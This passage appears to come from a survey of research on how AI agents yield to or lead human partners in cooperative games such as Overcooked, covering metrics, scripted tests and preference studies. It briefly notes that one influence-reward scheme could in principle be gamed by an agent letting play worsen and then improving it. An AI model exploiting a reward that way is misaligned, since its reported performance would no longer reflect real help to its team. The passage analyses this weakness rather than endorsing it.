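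With new level-1 partners, the level-2 agent committed first in about 80% of episodes. In 84% of those, the partner's first ingredient belonged to the agent's recipe. Agents trained by other methods with fixed partners committed first in 23% to 46% of episodes.

The team succeeded in 88.7% of episodes when the agent led and 83.1% when it followed, but the difference was not significant. This comparison leaves out episodes in which no salad reached the plate, so it can't show whether leading prevents stalemates in which neither player commits.

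When its partners could make only some of the salads, the agent instead learned to pick up one ingredient and hold it while the partner reacted. Partners that could use the ingredient picked up one of their own after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 for those that couldn't. When the first choice was unsuitable, the agent switched in 61% of cases to something the partner could make. Episodes lasted 40 steps, so a wrong first choice left less time to finish. Only 21% of the episodes with a switch succeeded, but none succeeded without one.

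The type of training partner mattered more than the network design. In tests with adaptive partners that could make every salad, the researchers' network succeeded in 63% of episodes after training with fixed partners and 82% after training with adaptive ones. The same change in training raised the success rates of five other designs from 35–56% to 68–92%.

An agent based on a language model did even better than NestRL with these partners, by 7 percentage points. But it did 44 points worse when partners could make only some salads, because it needed several episodes to work out what each partner could do.

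#### The study with 25 people

Biswas and colleagues recruited 25 people online. Each played two rounds of five episodes with the NestRL agent and two with PACE, an agent that explores to identify its partner's type. The NestRL teams delivered a salad in 79.6% of episodes, compared with 52.0% for PACE (p = .024). NestRL teams also improved over the five episodes of a round, while PACE teams stayed about the same.

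People rated NestRL as more adaptive (4.42 against 2.56 out of 7, p = .018) and felt less rushed with it. They also rated it as more proactive, but that difference was not significant (p = .071).

The study doesn't show how much of this came from training in levels. People played with a version of PACE that had trained with fixed partners. A version trained with adaptive partners did as well as NestRL in simulation (83% and 82%), but the researchers didn't test it with people. They also report who committed first only for games with programs, so the agent may have led people or may have been quicker to follow them.

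### Steering a team towards good patterns

In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) reward influence directly with a method called Influence-Based Team Steering (IBTS). They first train a pool of teams in which an agent earns a bonus when its action makes a teammate more likely to take an important action in the next few steps. Suppose a teammate has a 20% chance of doing this based on the state of the kitchen alone, and the agent raises it to 50% by putting an onion on the counter. The agent then earns a bonus based on the difference, 0.3.

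In the second stage, a predictor learns to recognise which team in the pool the current play resembles. If $p_t(m)$ is the probability it gives to team $m$ and $S(m)$ is that team's quality from 0 to 1, the quality of the current play is

$$Q(h_t) = \sum_m p_t(m)\,S(m)$$

where $h_t$ is the recent history of the game. The final agent then trains with partners from the pool and earns a second bonus whenever $Q$ rises over the next few steps. Suppose the pool has a good team (0.9) and a poor one (0.4). If the probability of the good team rises from 0.3 to 0.6, $Q$ rises from 0.55 to 0.70 and the bonus is based on an increase of 0.15.

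The agent isn't penalised when $Q$ falls. Sheng and Paleja chose this to keep training stable, but in principle an agent could earn the same bonus repeatedly by letting play get worse and then improving it. They don't report that this happened. The first bonus has a different weakness, since changing what a teammate does isn't always useful. Sheng and Paleja acknowledge this and use the team scores to guide the final agent towards helpful influence.

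The agent was tested with three kinds of partner, including trained programs and a language model told to act agreeable, extraverted or neurotic. With the trained programs, its clearest advantage was in Pipeline, a kitchen where onions have to pass through several steps before they reach a pot. With the language model, it averaged 186.9 points, compared with 158.6 for GAMMA, the best alternative.

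The third test involved 30 people. Ten played alone with each agent, and the other 20 played in pairs with an agent as a third teammate. IBTS scored significantly higher than both alternatives in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size. In two-player Pipeline, it scored 251.4, against 217.0 and 173.7. In three-player Forced Coordination, it scored 479.1, against 435.1 and 423.0.

The game advanced only after every player had chosen an action, so a person could stop to think without losing any time. That makes it easier to notice and follow an agent's lead than in a kitchen game that runs in real time. The main measure was again the score. In a questionnaire, people still trusted the agents less than they trusted human teammates.

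## Measuring assertiveness, deference and blocking

Two teams can earn the same score while dividing the work differently. In a study reported in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people playing Overcooked with an AI tended to deliver soups instead of filling the pots, with no visible effect on the score.

*Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) measured how much players relied on each other by counting useful hand-offs. A hand-off is useful if one player puts down an item, the other picks it up, and it ends up in a delivered soup. Passing the same onion back and forth doesn't count. In games between people and trained agents in Forced Coordination, where every soup needs a hand-off, teams with more useful hand-offs tended to score higher (r = 0.81). In Counter Circuit, where either player can cook alone, the correlation was only 0.19. Two of the agents each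 scored 120 there when paired with a copy of itself, but one pair made about ten useful hand-offs and the other about two.

A person may also do an idle agent's share of the work, which makes the agent look cooperative. The score doesn't show who waited at a passage either, so a tester has to go through the game record step by step to find out who gave way.

### Finding encounters in the log

A game log lists each player's position, held item and attempted action at every step. It's better to start by marking the contested areas on the map, such as the passage or the only cell next to a pot, than by counting collisions. Counting collisions is easiest, but it misses every encounter in which both players hold back. An encounter begins when both players are within, say, three steps of a contested area and both need it for their next job. It ends when one player goes through or leaves the area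 to the other by taking another route. If neither happens before the game ends, the encounter is unresolved. Encounters that begin in the last few steps should be left out because the players had no time to resolve them.

The item a player is holding usually shows what they need next. For example, a player with an onion is probably heading for a pot with room in it. In a simulator, the tester can also remove the partner and rerun the same moment, as described at the start.

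The three-step limit matters because players who are far apart have no reason to react yet. *Responsibility and Engagement* (2025), which evaluates robots moving among people, deals with the same problem. Two people who are 100 metres apart and walking straight towards each other have the highest possible "conflict potential", although neither needs to do anything. The paper therefore multiplies the conflict potential $CP$ by a weight that grows as they approach:

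$$C(t) = CP(t)\Big(1 - \frac{T - t}{W}\Big) \quad \text{for } T - W \le t \le T$$

Here $T$ is the moment when they are closest and $W$ is the length of the window before it. Outside the window, $C$ is zero. With a 4-second window, a head-on approach has a weight of 0.25 three seconds before $T$ and 0.75 one second before. A tester could start the encounter when $C$ passes a chosen value, which suits a corridor better than counting cells does.

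For each encounter, the tester then records who went through first, how many steps each player lost, whether either took a detour, and what each was carrying. A player who needs 9 steps for a trip that would take 5 in an empty kitchen has lost 4, whether by waiting or by taking a detour.

Traffic researchers can record who crossed first, and by how much time, in a single number. *Post-encroachment time*, as *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) defines it, is the time between one road user leaving a shared area and another entering it. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) adds a sign, positive if the other road user crossed first and negative if the automated car did. If a person leaves the passage at step 12 and the agent enters at step 14, the value is +2.

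In the assessment, a positive value counts as the car having yielded. But in an ordinary log the person may just have arrived earlier, so the value's sign is only useful for encounters already classed as contested. The measure is undefined for a stalemate, because nobody crosses.

An agent can also put pressure on someone before either of them goes through. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) scores an action by the share of the other party's options that it removes. In one example, an agent accelerates towards the one in front, which can then no longer slow down. This removes half of the leader's options, so it scores 0.5. If the leader instead slows down slightly, which the paper calls acting assertively, it stops the follower from accelerating and scores 0.2. Such a score could detect an agent that stands in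 a doorway until the person walks away, even if they never collide. But it treats all options alike, and a person in a corridor may care only about being able to keep walking.

### A log of 40 encounters

Suppose an agent and a person play ten games of 400 steps each, and the log contains 40 contested encounters.

| Outcome | Encounters | Ended by a detour | Steps the agent lost | Steps the person lost |
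|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent passes first | 26 | 6 | 26 | 104 |
| Person passes first | 10 | 3 | 30 | 10 |
| Never resolved | 4 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 40 | 9 | 156 | 214 |

The agent gave way in 10 of the 36 resolved encounters, so its yield rate is 10/36, or 28%, and the person's is 72%. The unresolved share is 4/40, or 10%. It belongs next to the yield rate in any report because the yield rate excludes those four encounters. If those four had been resolved, the agent would have given way in 10 to 14 of the 40 encounters, or 25% to 35%.

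Thirty-six encounters are too few to estimate the yield rate precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 44%, and it assumes the encounters are independent. They aren't if one person supplied all of them, since that person may have settled on a habit in the first game. Ten people with four encounters each would give a better estimate of how the agent treats people in general.

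Blocked time shows which encounters cause the most delay, which the yield rate can't show. The four stalemates make up a tenth of the encounters but account for 200 of the 370 lost steps. Making this agent more deferential in the other 36 encounters might therefore save very little time. The person also lost more steps than the agent did, and nearly half of the person's lost steps came from encounters in which the agent went first.

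If this team had 62 blocked moves and delivered 31 soups, it had 2 collisions per delivery, the measure Kang and colleagues used. The log also records who tried to move each time. If the person made 50 of the 62 attempts, most of the collisions happened when the person walked into an agent that was already in the way.

### Separating assertiveness from need

An agent's raw yield rate depends on both how assertive it is and how often it had a good reason to go first. An agent with a yield rate of 28% may look assertive only because it was usually the one carrying soup or facing a long detour, when a considerate person would have let it through anyway.

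To separate them, the tester sorts the encounters by which player had the greater need. A shortest-path search gives the length of each player's detour. If going round would take the agent 6 extra steps and the person 2, the agent has the greater need. The tester can also judge urgency from the players' jobs. A player with a finished soup has more reason to hurry than one bringing an onion to a full pot. If one player has the longer detour and the other has the more urgent job, the encounter can go in a middle group. The tester should write these rules down before looking at who went first, because any outcome is easy to justify afterwards.

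Here are two agents that both gave way in 10 of 36 resolved encounters.

| Who had the greater need | Encounters | Agent A gave way | Agent B gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 14 | 1 (7%) | 4 (29%) |
| About equal | 10 | 2 (20%) | 3 (30%) |
| The person | 12 | 7 (58%) | 3 (25%) |
| All | 36 | 10 (28%) | 10 (28%) |

Agent A mostly goes first when it has the better reason and gives way more often than not when the person does. Agent B pays little attention to need. Most people would probably rather share a kitchen with agent A, but the raw rate doesn't distinguish the two agents.

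The raw yield rate also changes with the kitchen layout. If the person had the greater need in two thirds of the encounters, and the other two groups were equally common, agent A's yield rate would be about 43% without any change in its behavior. Comparing raw yield rates from different layouts is therefore risky. The middle row is the best single measure of assertiveness because neither player has a better claim there, but ten encounters are too few to rely on.

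### Tests with scripted partners

People learn, lose patience and have good days, which makes small differences between agents hard to find. Knott and colleagues tried playing their agents with people and found the results so noisy that they would have needed huge samples. A scripted partner does the same thing every time. Three simple scripts cover most of what a tester needs to know about a passage:

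- a partner that enters the passage and never moves again
- a partner that always backs out
- a partner that holds its ground for $n$ steps and then backs out.

Each script on its own leaves some agents looking alike, but together they distinguish the main habits.

| Agent's habit | Partner never moves | Partner always yields | Partner yields after 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way at once | Backs out at once | Goes when the way is clear | Backs out at once |
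| Insists for 3 steps | Backs out after 3 steps | Goes at once | Backs out after 3 steps |
| Never gives way | Stalemate | Goes at once | Goes after 5 steps |
| Passive | Stalemate | Stays put | Stays put |

A stubborn agent and a passive one both end in a stalemate with a partner that never moves. Testing them with a partner that always yields shows the difference, because the stubborn agent goes through the passage, while the passive one is too deferential to enter it even when it's empty.

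Raising $n$ one step at a time shows how long the agent holds out. If the agent goes first with every partner that gives in within 2 steps, and backs out when the partner holds out for 4 or more, the agent holds out for about 3 steps. Repeating the same script ten times in one game shows whether an agent with memory changes its behavior once it knows its partner.

#### Knott and colleagues' unit tests

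Software engineers test a program by writing down unusual inputs and the correct output for each. Knott and colleagues applied this idea to kitchen agents when they tested their clones. They listed ten kinds of situation, ran each one 50 times from several starting positions and recorded how often the agent succeeded. They varied the starting positions because a learned agent's behaviour can change with details that shouldn't matter, such as which counter a plate is on.

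Three of the ten situations test whether the agent gives way. In one, the agent is standing in its partner's path and has to move. In another, both hold the same item but the partner is closer to using it, so the agent has to put its own down. In the third, the partner is blocking a dispenser, so the agent has to take the item from a counter. In two other situations, the partner stands still or acts at random, and the agent passes if it takes over the partner's jobs.

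None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65% on the tests. When agents began their practice games from moments in recordings of people, their test scores rose, but their average reward with 20 human models that they hadn't trained with stayed the same or fell, depending on the kind of partner they had trained with. A designer who looked only at the reward would have concluded that the change was useless or harmful.

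The tests are a one-sided measure of assertiveness. In all three situations about giving way, the agent has to adapt to the other player, so an agent that always gave way could pass all three. Knott and colleagues also dropped any situation without an obvious right answer, which makes sense for finding faults but excludes encounters in which both players have an equal claim. In those encounters, a tester can record what the agent does without marking it right or wrong.

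Passing a test doesn't prove that the agent noticed what its partner was doing. Knott and colleagues' hand-built planner had no memory apart from a rule for getting unstuck, yet at its most capable settings it passed 75% of the tests meant to require memory.

#### Unhelpful partners and pushy chefs

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 250 test scenarios for learning agents, some of them in Overcooked-style kitchens. In a scenario called "Succeed despite an unhelpful partner", the partner never moves. This tests different things in different kitchens. In Asymmetric Advantages, the partner is in a separate area and can't get in the way, so the agent only has to recognise that it must cook alone. In Cramped Room, the partner stands in front of one of the supplies, so the agent has to use another.

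A larger kitchen has nine players and a counter down the middle with a gap that only one player can use at a time. One player is a chef "who expects others to get out of their way" and keeps carrying tomatoes through the gap. The other eight can pass things over the counter to leave the gap free. This tests whether a group can work around one stubborn player.

All these scenarios score agents by reward, so they don't show how long an agent waited before it changed its plan. Agapiou and colleagues also suggest measuring the average reward of the other players, to see whether the agents under test made them worse off. This is useful when players have separate rewards, but it adds no information when everyone receives the same reward.

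Scripted partners can test how agents divide roles as well as how they share space. Biswas and colleagues wrote a partner for Counter Circuit that kept putting onions on the central counter for the agent to pick up. They paired it with agents trained by four methods, including Fictitious Co-Play. The best agent accepted about a quarter of these offers, and two accepted none. The agents also left 70% to 98% of people's offers unused in that kitchen. In Forced Coordination, where the agents had no other way to get the items, they left 37% to 41% unused. An agent that ignores an onion on the counter puts its own plan ahead of its partner's, even though the two never touch.

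### When both players want the best result but see it differently

The tests so far mostly involve paths and tools, but two players can also disagree about what is best for the team because they have different information. *Stubborn* (Rachum, Nakar and Mirsky, 2023) introduces a small game for studying this. In its example, a guide dog blocks its handler's way because of an obstruction or a passing vehicle, while the handler, who can't see the danger, pushes it to move forward. The handler can judge how serious the danger is by pushing harder and finding out how long the dog resists.

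In the game, two agents choose between a left and a right reward, each worth between 0 and 10 points. Neither agent knows the true values, but each receives its own noisy estimate of both. If they choose the same side, both receive its true value, and two new rewards appear. If they choose different sides, both get nothing and have to choose again. If both switch at the same moment, the game picks one of the rewards at random and gives it to both, so either agent can end any disagreement immediately by switching.

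The probability $\zeta_{n,d}$ measures an agent's stubbornness. It is the chance that the agent chooses left again after $n$ turns of disagreement in which it always chose left, when it estimates that left is worth $d$ points more than right.

A rough calculation shows what a sensible agent would do. Suppose its partner switches on the next turn with probability $y$, a lost turn costs $v$ points, and the agent will give in on the following turn if insisting fails. By insisting, it gains $d/2$ on average if the partner switches, compared with a random pick if both had switched. If the partner holds out, it loses $v$. Insisting is better when

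$$\frac{yd}{2} > (1-y)v \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad y > \frac{2v}{2v+d}$$

A pair that always agreed at once on the better reward would average about 6.7 points per turn. With $v = 6$ and $d = 5$, insisting is worthwhile only if the partner switches with probability above 0.71. At $d = 9$, the threshold is still 0.57. If the partner keeps choosing right, it probably estimates that right is better, which suggests that the real advantage of left is smaller than $d$.

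Rachum and colleagues trained two agents with separate networks in episodes of 40 turns, then calculated $\zeta$ for $d = 5$ and $n$ from 0 to 4. The longer the partner had held out, the less likely the agent was to insist, although it still estimated that its own choice was 5 points better. Rachum and colleagues conclude that the agents used their partner's stubbornness as a signal.

Another possible explanation is that the agent may have learned only that long disagreements reduce its reward, since after $n$ turns of disagreement both agents have been stubborn for $n$ turns. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could train an agent with a partner that insists for a random number of turns, regardless of its estimates. If the agent still learned to give in at the same rate, its partner's information wouldn't be the reason. Rachum and colleagues also tried a version in which one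 agent had better estimates. They hoped that agents would show how reliable their own estimates were by how hard they insisted, but the agents didn't learn to do this.

The paper describes these results as preliminary. They come from one pair of agents, whose reward was only slightly higher at the end of training than at the start, and no people took part.

The measure is also useful outside this game. In a kitchen, $n$ can be the number of steps for which the agent has been blocked and $d$ the number of extra steps its detour would take. The agent described earlier, which insists for four steps and then goes round, would have $\zeta = 1$ for $n$ from 0 to 3 and $\zeta = 0$ after that. If $\zeta$ stays near 1 as $n$ grows, the agent never gives up. If $\zeta$ barely changes with $d$, the agent ignores how much it needs the passage.

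### Asking the people who played

A log can record that a person waited 4 steps, but not whether they minded, so researchers also use questionnaires. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, 73 people rated statements from 1 to 5 after each game, including "The agent frequently got in my way" and one about whether its behaviour was frustrating. The first statement measures blocking more directly than a general rating of teamwork would, but its ratings don't distinguish an agent that insists from one that freezes. Each person also played only one 200-step game with each type of agent, so the ratings record first impressions.

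Written comments can be more specific. In the *CooT* study, 36 people played eight rounds in a ring-shaped kitchen with each of four agents and wrote a comment about each agent, 144 in total. Besides CooT, the agents were one trained to imitate other agents' play; MEP, which trained with a deliberately varied pool of partners; and HSP, whose training partners had hidden preferences. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, picked out the negative comments and those that mentioned adaptation, and a researcher checked its choices.

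| Agent | Negative comments | Comments mentioning adaptation | People who chose it as the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 13 | 9 | 18 |
| MEP | 11 | 4 | 8 |
| HSP | 21 | 5 | 5 |
| Clone | 19 | 3 | 5 |

The "negative" comments include complaints as different as blocking and picking up plates too early. About six comments complain that CooT blocked the path, about six that MEP did, about seven that the clone did and at least nine that HSP did. Half of the participants preferred CooT, although it drew about as many complaints about blocking as MEP. One person wrote that they and CooT often stood looking at each other for a long while, which sounds like a stalemate.

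The coding wasn't blind, because the instructions to the language model named the four methods. The model also had to ignore negative comments that mentioned improvement, which favours an agent that people think is learning. The results are inconsistent too. One participant wrote that MEP sometimes blocked the way and that CooT often blocked the road, but only the comment about MEP is on the negative list. Other researchers could improve the coding by hiding the methods' names, giving blocking its own category, and having two people code the comments separately.

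People can also mistake their own learning for the agent's. One participant wrote that the clone "learns very fast", although it carried nothing over from one round to the next. Presumably the person had learned how to work with it. A comment that an agent got better at giving way may likewise come from someone who has stopped blocking it, so researchers need the log to tell whether the person or the agent changed.

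### Readings that mislead

A low collision count can mean that the person did all the avoiding. Suppose a person bumps into an agent 12 times in the first game and then learns to go around it. By the fifth game they collide only twice, but the person makes five detours of 4 extra steps each. The agent hasn't changed, and the person loses 20 steps per game avoiding it.

| Result | Another possible cause | How to check |
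|---|---|---|
| Few encounters | The person avoids the passage altogether | Compare the person's routes with those they take alone |
| High yield rate | The agent freezes or wanders off | Pair it with a partner that always yields |
| Agent yields more in later games | The person has learned when it gives way | Run the same scripts before and after |
| Few stalemates with a clone | The rule for stuck clones ended them | Turn the rule off and test again |
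| Yield rate near 50% | The agent always goes first with some people and never with others | Calculate a rate for each person |
| Short waits | The person gives up after one step | Use a partner that holds out longer |

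## What human partners prefer

People may like a partner that gives way simply because it gives way. But they may also like it because they can predict it, because it doesn't outscore them, or because it leaves them something useful to do. Most of the ratings described so far, including those in which people found Cross-Environment Cooperation agents the least frustrating, compare agents that differ in several of these respects at once.

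### Five agents in a target-catching game

For *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) built five agents that differ in exactly known ways. A person and an agent share a round arena, and targets drift across it in straight lines. Each target is worth between 0 and 15 points and disappears when either player reaches it. The person clicks on a target and the game steers their avatar there, so they only decide what to chase. The goal is a high team score, but the screen also shows each player's own score and marks the target each is chasing.

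A contested encounter in this game is a moment when both players want the same target. All five agents use the same planner, which compares every sequence of up to three targets and picks the most valuable, but they differ in the rules added to it. The last two columns show how often people chose each agent over the one it was paired with when the arena held at most 5 or at most 15 targets.

| Agent | How it treats the person's targets | Chosen, 5 targets | Chosen, 15 targets |
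|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Doesn't know what the person clicked on, so it may chase the same target | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Leaves the clicked target and any others the person will collect on the way | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Same as Omit, and only considers targets it can catch in the half of the arena away from the person | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Same as Omit, but pauses before each new target for about as long as the person does | 50% | 54% |
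| Bottom-Feeder | Same as Omit, but goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

Each of the 287 participants played with two of the agents for three minutes each and then picked one. They did the same with the other number of targets. The two agents had new names and colours the second time, so people would judge them afresh.

People preferred every other agent to the Ignorant agent at both target densities. With 5 targets, 82% of people chose Omit over it, even though teams with the Ignorant agent had the highest scores. Omit's teams came a close second, and with 15 targets they scored slightly higher than the Ignorant agent's teams, though not significantly. Giving way therefore did little to lower these teams' scores. One reason may be that when two players chase the same target, one of them wastes the trip.

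#### Steals and unequal scores

Mayer and colleagues count a *steal* when one player marks a target first and the other takes it. The Ignorant agent stole the most. To find out what drove people's choices, the researchers modeled the odds of choosing one agent over another based on the differences between them. The table shows Bayes factors, which measure how strongly the data support including each difference in the model. A value near 1 means the data barely favor including or excluding it, and the researchers treat values above 10 as strong evidence for including it.

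| Difference between the two agents | 5 targets | 15 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steals by the agent | 8,102 | 2.5 |
| Gap between the person's and the agent's scores | 7.1 | 272 |
| The person's score | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| The agent's score | 1.4 | 0.8 |

People were less likely to choose an agent that stole more or that left a wider gap between the two scores. Steals mattered most with 5 targets, probably because a person who lost one had few others to chase. People minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. The number of points either player scored had no clear effect.

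The model can't fully separate stealing from unequal scores. The two tend to go together, since the Ignorant agent stole the most, scored the most and left its human partners with the lowest scores. It would help to test an agent that steals targets but slows down until the scores match, and another that never steals but outscores the person through speed. The score gap may matter less in a kitchen that displays only a team score, because people can't see who is ahead.

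These measurements predicted only 62% of choices in held-out data, compared with 50% for guessing. People's questionnaire ratings predicted 84% of choices with 5 targets and 81% with 15. But people filled in the questionnaire just before choosing, and rating a statement like "The bot was fun to play with" is close to stating a preference.

#### More giving way doesn't always help

Four of the agents leave the person's clicked target alone, so comparing them shows what else people want from a partner. The Bottom-Feeder also leaves the person the most valuable targets, which made it the most popular agent when there were 5 targets. With 15 targets, there were more good ones than one person could catch, so leaving them to the person was less useful. In that condition, 84% of people preferred Omit, and people rated the Bottom-Feeder the least competent agent.

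An agent that never takes the person's target can still finish far ahead because it decides faster. The Delay agent's pauses were meant to prevent this, and with 5 targets people scored higher with it than with any other agent. Yet 77% of those who compared it with Omit with 5 targets chose Omit, which suggests that even scores were not the main thing people wanted.

The Divide agent stays away from its human partner, which presumably makes it easier to plan around. People preferred it to Omit when there were 15 targets (71%) but not when there were 5 (43%). With so few targets, half of the arena may not contain one worth chasing.

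All five agents were planners with hand-written rules, so the study shows what people want from a partner, not what learning produces. Learning could even produce the unpopular behaviour, because with 5 targets, an agent trained only on the team score would have a slight reason to behave like the Ignorant one. The other four agents learned from a click exactly which target the person wanted, which a kitchen agent can't do. They always gave up that target, even if they had almost reached it, so the study can't show how people would feel about an agent that gives way only when the person has the greater need.

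### Warmth, competence and keeping a partner

In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) trained agents by self-play in Coins, a game in which two players move around a small room and pick up coins in either player's colour. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, and if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. A player always gains by taking the nearest coin, but the pair does best if both stick to their own colour.

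The researchers trained half of the agents to maximise only their own reward. They trained the others to aim for an equal split between their own reward and the other player's, and as a result these agents left coins of the other colour alone. During the games with people, a separate module overrode half of the actions of some agents, which made them clumsy. This gave four agents, each either selfish or considerate and either steady or clumsy.

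In all, 501 people took part in three studies. After each one-minute game, they rated their partner from 1 to 5 on how "warm", "well-intentioned", "competent" and "intelligent" it was. The researchers averaged the first two ratings into a warmth score and the other two into a competence score. As intended, people found the considerate agents warmer and the steady ones more competent.

In the first two studies, 200 people played with all four agents and stated how much they preferred one to another. In the third, 301 people played one game with one agent and then chose whether to play the next with the same agent or alone. They earned money for points, so this choice could affect their earnings.

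How warm people rated a partner was the best predictor of their preference in all three studies. In the third, each extra point of warmth roughly doubled the odds that a person kept the partner (odds ratio 2.10), which would raise an even chance to 68%. Competence did not significantly affect that choice. In the first two studies, people slightly preferred partners they considered less competent (odds ratios 0.78 and 0.81). McKee and colleagues hadn't expected this and left the explanation to later research.

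In Coins, people preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the steady one, possibly because a selfish agent that moves efficiently takes more of their coins than one that fumbles. Coins is a *mixed-motive* game, meaning that the players' interests partly conflict, so a partner's skill can be used against you. The competence result probably wouldn't carry over to a kitchen game with shared reward, where a clumsy partner means less soup for both players.

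The warmth result is more likely to carry over to games where both players always receive the same reward, but money complicates it too. In the second and third studies, the researchers added 2 points to every payoff so that nobody lost points. A player who took a coin of their own colour then earned 3 points and gave the other player 2. A player who took the other colour earned 3 and gave nothing. People therefore had a financial reason to keep a considerate partner, which they wouldn't have if rewards were shared. Still, warmth predicted people's choices even after the researchers accounted for their scores, so money wasn't their only reason.

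Warmth in Coins differs somewhat from deference. A considerate agent leaves the person's coins alone even when the person is on the other side of the room, so it may never have occasion to yield. Selfish agents made people angry, but some people were also uneasy about how much the considerate ones left them. One described a partner as "almost too cautious in going after coins", and another felt bad about taking points from their partner.

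### How little the final score predicts

In the card game Hanabi, players share one score and never have to move out of each other's way. Each player sees the other's cards but not their own, and the two can exchange only a limited number of hints. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) uses Hanabi to test which measurable properties of an agent predict how much people like it. In the study, 241 people each played four games with one agent and four with another, and rated each agent's performance and teamwork after its four games.

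The score that a person and an agent reached together only weakly predicted the ratings (r = 0.35), accounting for about 12% of the variation. Part of that correlation came from including an agent that played at random, which people were almost certain to dislike. Without that agent, the correlation was 0.20 and the score accounted for about 4% of the variation. Two properties that a tester can measure without any people predicted the ratings better: how varied the agent's actions were, and how often it made *dominated* moves, which are worse than another available move whatever the hidden cards turn out to be.

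The results also suggest that people don't necessarily prefer agents that score well with other kinds of AI agent, although many of the training methods described earlier were judged mainly on such scores. Mayer and colleagues cite an earlier Hanabi study in which people preferred rule-based agents to learned ones. But people evidently don't object to agents just for being learned, since some of the highest ratings in the 2025 study went to agents trained with off-belief learning, a method designed to keep agents from relying on private conventions.

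### Being able to predict a partner or control it

People may like an agent that gives way because they can predict what it will do next. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, separated predictability from control in the five Overcooked kitchens. They trained an agent with extra rewards for particular jobs, such as putting onions in the pot or delivering soup. The size of each reward changed from game to game, and the agent could see it. After training, a person could make the agent favour or avoid a job by changing that job's reward setting.

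In the main experiment, 116 people played with three versions of the same trained agent. In the first, they chose the settings for onions and deliveries. In the second, they could see the settings but not change them. In the third, the settings were hidden. After each round, people rated the agent on a 21-point scale. The table shows how much higher they rated the first two versions than the third, after adjusting for the team's score.

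| Rating | Settings visible but fixed | Person chooses the settings |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | +1.76 | +2.09 |
| Effective | +0.39 (not significant) | +1.55 |
| Enjoyable | +0.18 (not significant) | +1.39 |

Seeing the agent's settings made it more predictable but hardly more enjoyable, while choosing the settings made it both more predictable and more enjoyable. When people could pick a partner for their last round in a kitchen, they mostly picked the one they could control. They enjoyed a partner less if they thought it had ignored its settings, especially if they had chosen the settings themselves.

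In Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Asymmetric Advantages, people tended to use this control to encourage one job and discourage the other, even though other settings scored at least as well and every delivery earned them a bonus. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as a sign that people want a predictable partner. But people may also have chosen these settings because a partner that only delivers soup leaves them a job of their own and has less need to cross their path. Asking them why would help distinguish these explanations.

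Designers can therefore make an agent likeable without having it give way. People may welcome an agent that insists on delivering every soup if they gave it that job.

### When people want the agent to take the lead

*Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Arreghini, Iani and colleagues (2026), provides the clearest counterexample to a general preference for deference. In the study, 18 people each built a seven-layer tower of toy bricks from memory three times: once alone, once with a robot that helped only when asked, and once with a robot that took the initiative. One brick for each layer was on the far side of the table. This second robot fetched the far brick as soon as the person had started a layer, and it pointed out mistakes.

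Twelve people (67%) preferred the robot that took the initiative, five (28%) preferred the one that waited for requests, and one preferred to work alone. Those who chose the robot that waited said they wanted more control. People finished fastest working alone, so most preferred a slower way of working that took less effort.

The study is small. If people had no preference between the two helpful robots, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 would turn up about 14% of the time. A hidden operator controlled the robot, so its timing was probably better than a learned agent's would be.

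Arreghini and colleagues describe a different result from the earlier experiment they built on, by Baraglia and colleagues (2017). People worked best with a robot that helped whenever it could, but most preferred to decide for themselves when it should help. Arreghini and colleagues think their participants were happier to be helped because their task, which involved memorising colours and fetching bricks, was harder.

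However, an agent can take the initiative without insisting, for example by starting jobs unprompted but still stepping aside in a passage. The robot in the tower task fetched bricks that the person would otherwise have had to stand up for, and it never competed with them for a brick or a place at the table. The robots that guided people in the earlier table-carrying and shared-control experiments came closer to insisting, with little effect on trust, but they gave up after people refused a few times.

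Mayer and colleagues' results support the claim that people dislike a partner that takes work they have already started, but not the broader claim that people prefer deferential partners. An agent can therefore choose its own work, and even lead, as long as it notices what the person has begun.

### Skill and time pressure

A beginner might welcome an agent that takes over, while an expert might find it annoying, but there is little evidence either way. In the 2025 Hanabi study, 93 people described themselves as familiar with the game, but the paper doesn't report their preferences separately. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varied whether the person or the agent had the shorter route through a maze. However, four of the researchers played the human part, and the study didn't measure which behaviour they preferred.

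None of the preference studies in this section varied time pressure either. Mayer and colleagues changed the number of targets, which affects how often players want the same one, but every round lasted three minutes. People in a hurry might care more about the score and forgive an agent for going first. They might also be angrier about every extra step it makes them take. Researchers could test this by having people choose between an assertive and a deferential agent twice, once with a tight deadline and once without.

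## Giving way in traffic and in crowds

A car that wrongly expects a driver to brake can injure someone, while an agent in the onion-soup kitchen that wrongly expects a person to step back only loses a little time. Even very good guesses aren't enough to prevent collisions. If a car pulls out in front of 50 drivers a day and each has a 99% chance of braking, one fails to brake every two days on average. The car then has to notice that the driver isn't braking and get out of the way in time.

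The other driver also has a separate goal and gains nothing when the car arrives on time. An encounter at a junction is therefore closer to the game of Chicken than to the kitchen, with a crash as the worst outcome for both. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, train a merging car whose limit on safety violations depends on the user's risk preference and the density of traffic. The user's preference therefore also affects the risk to the driver in the next lane, who has no say in it.

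### The freezing robot problem

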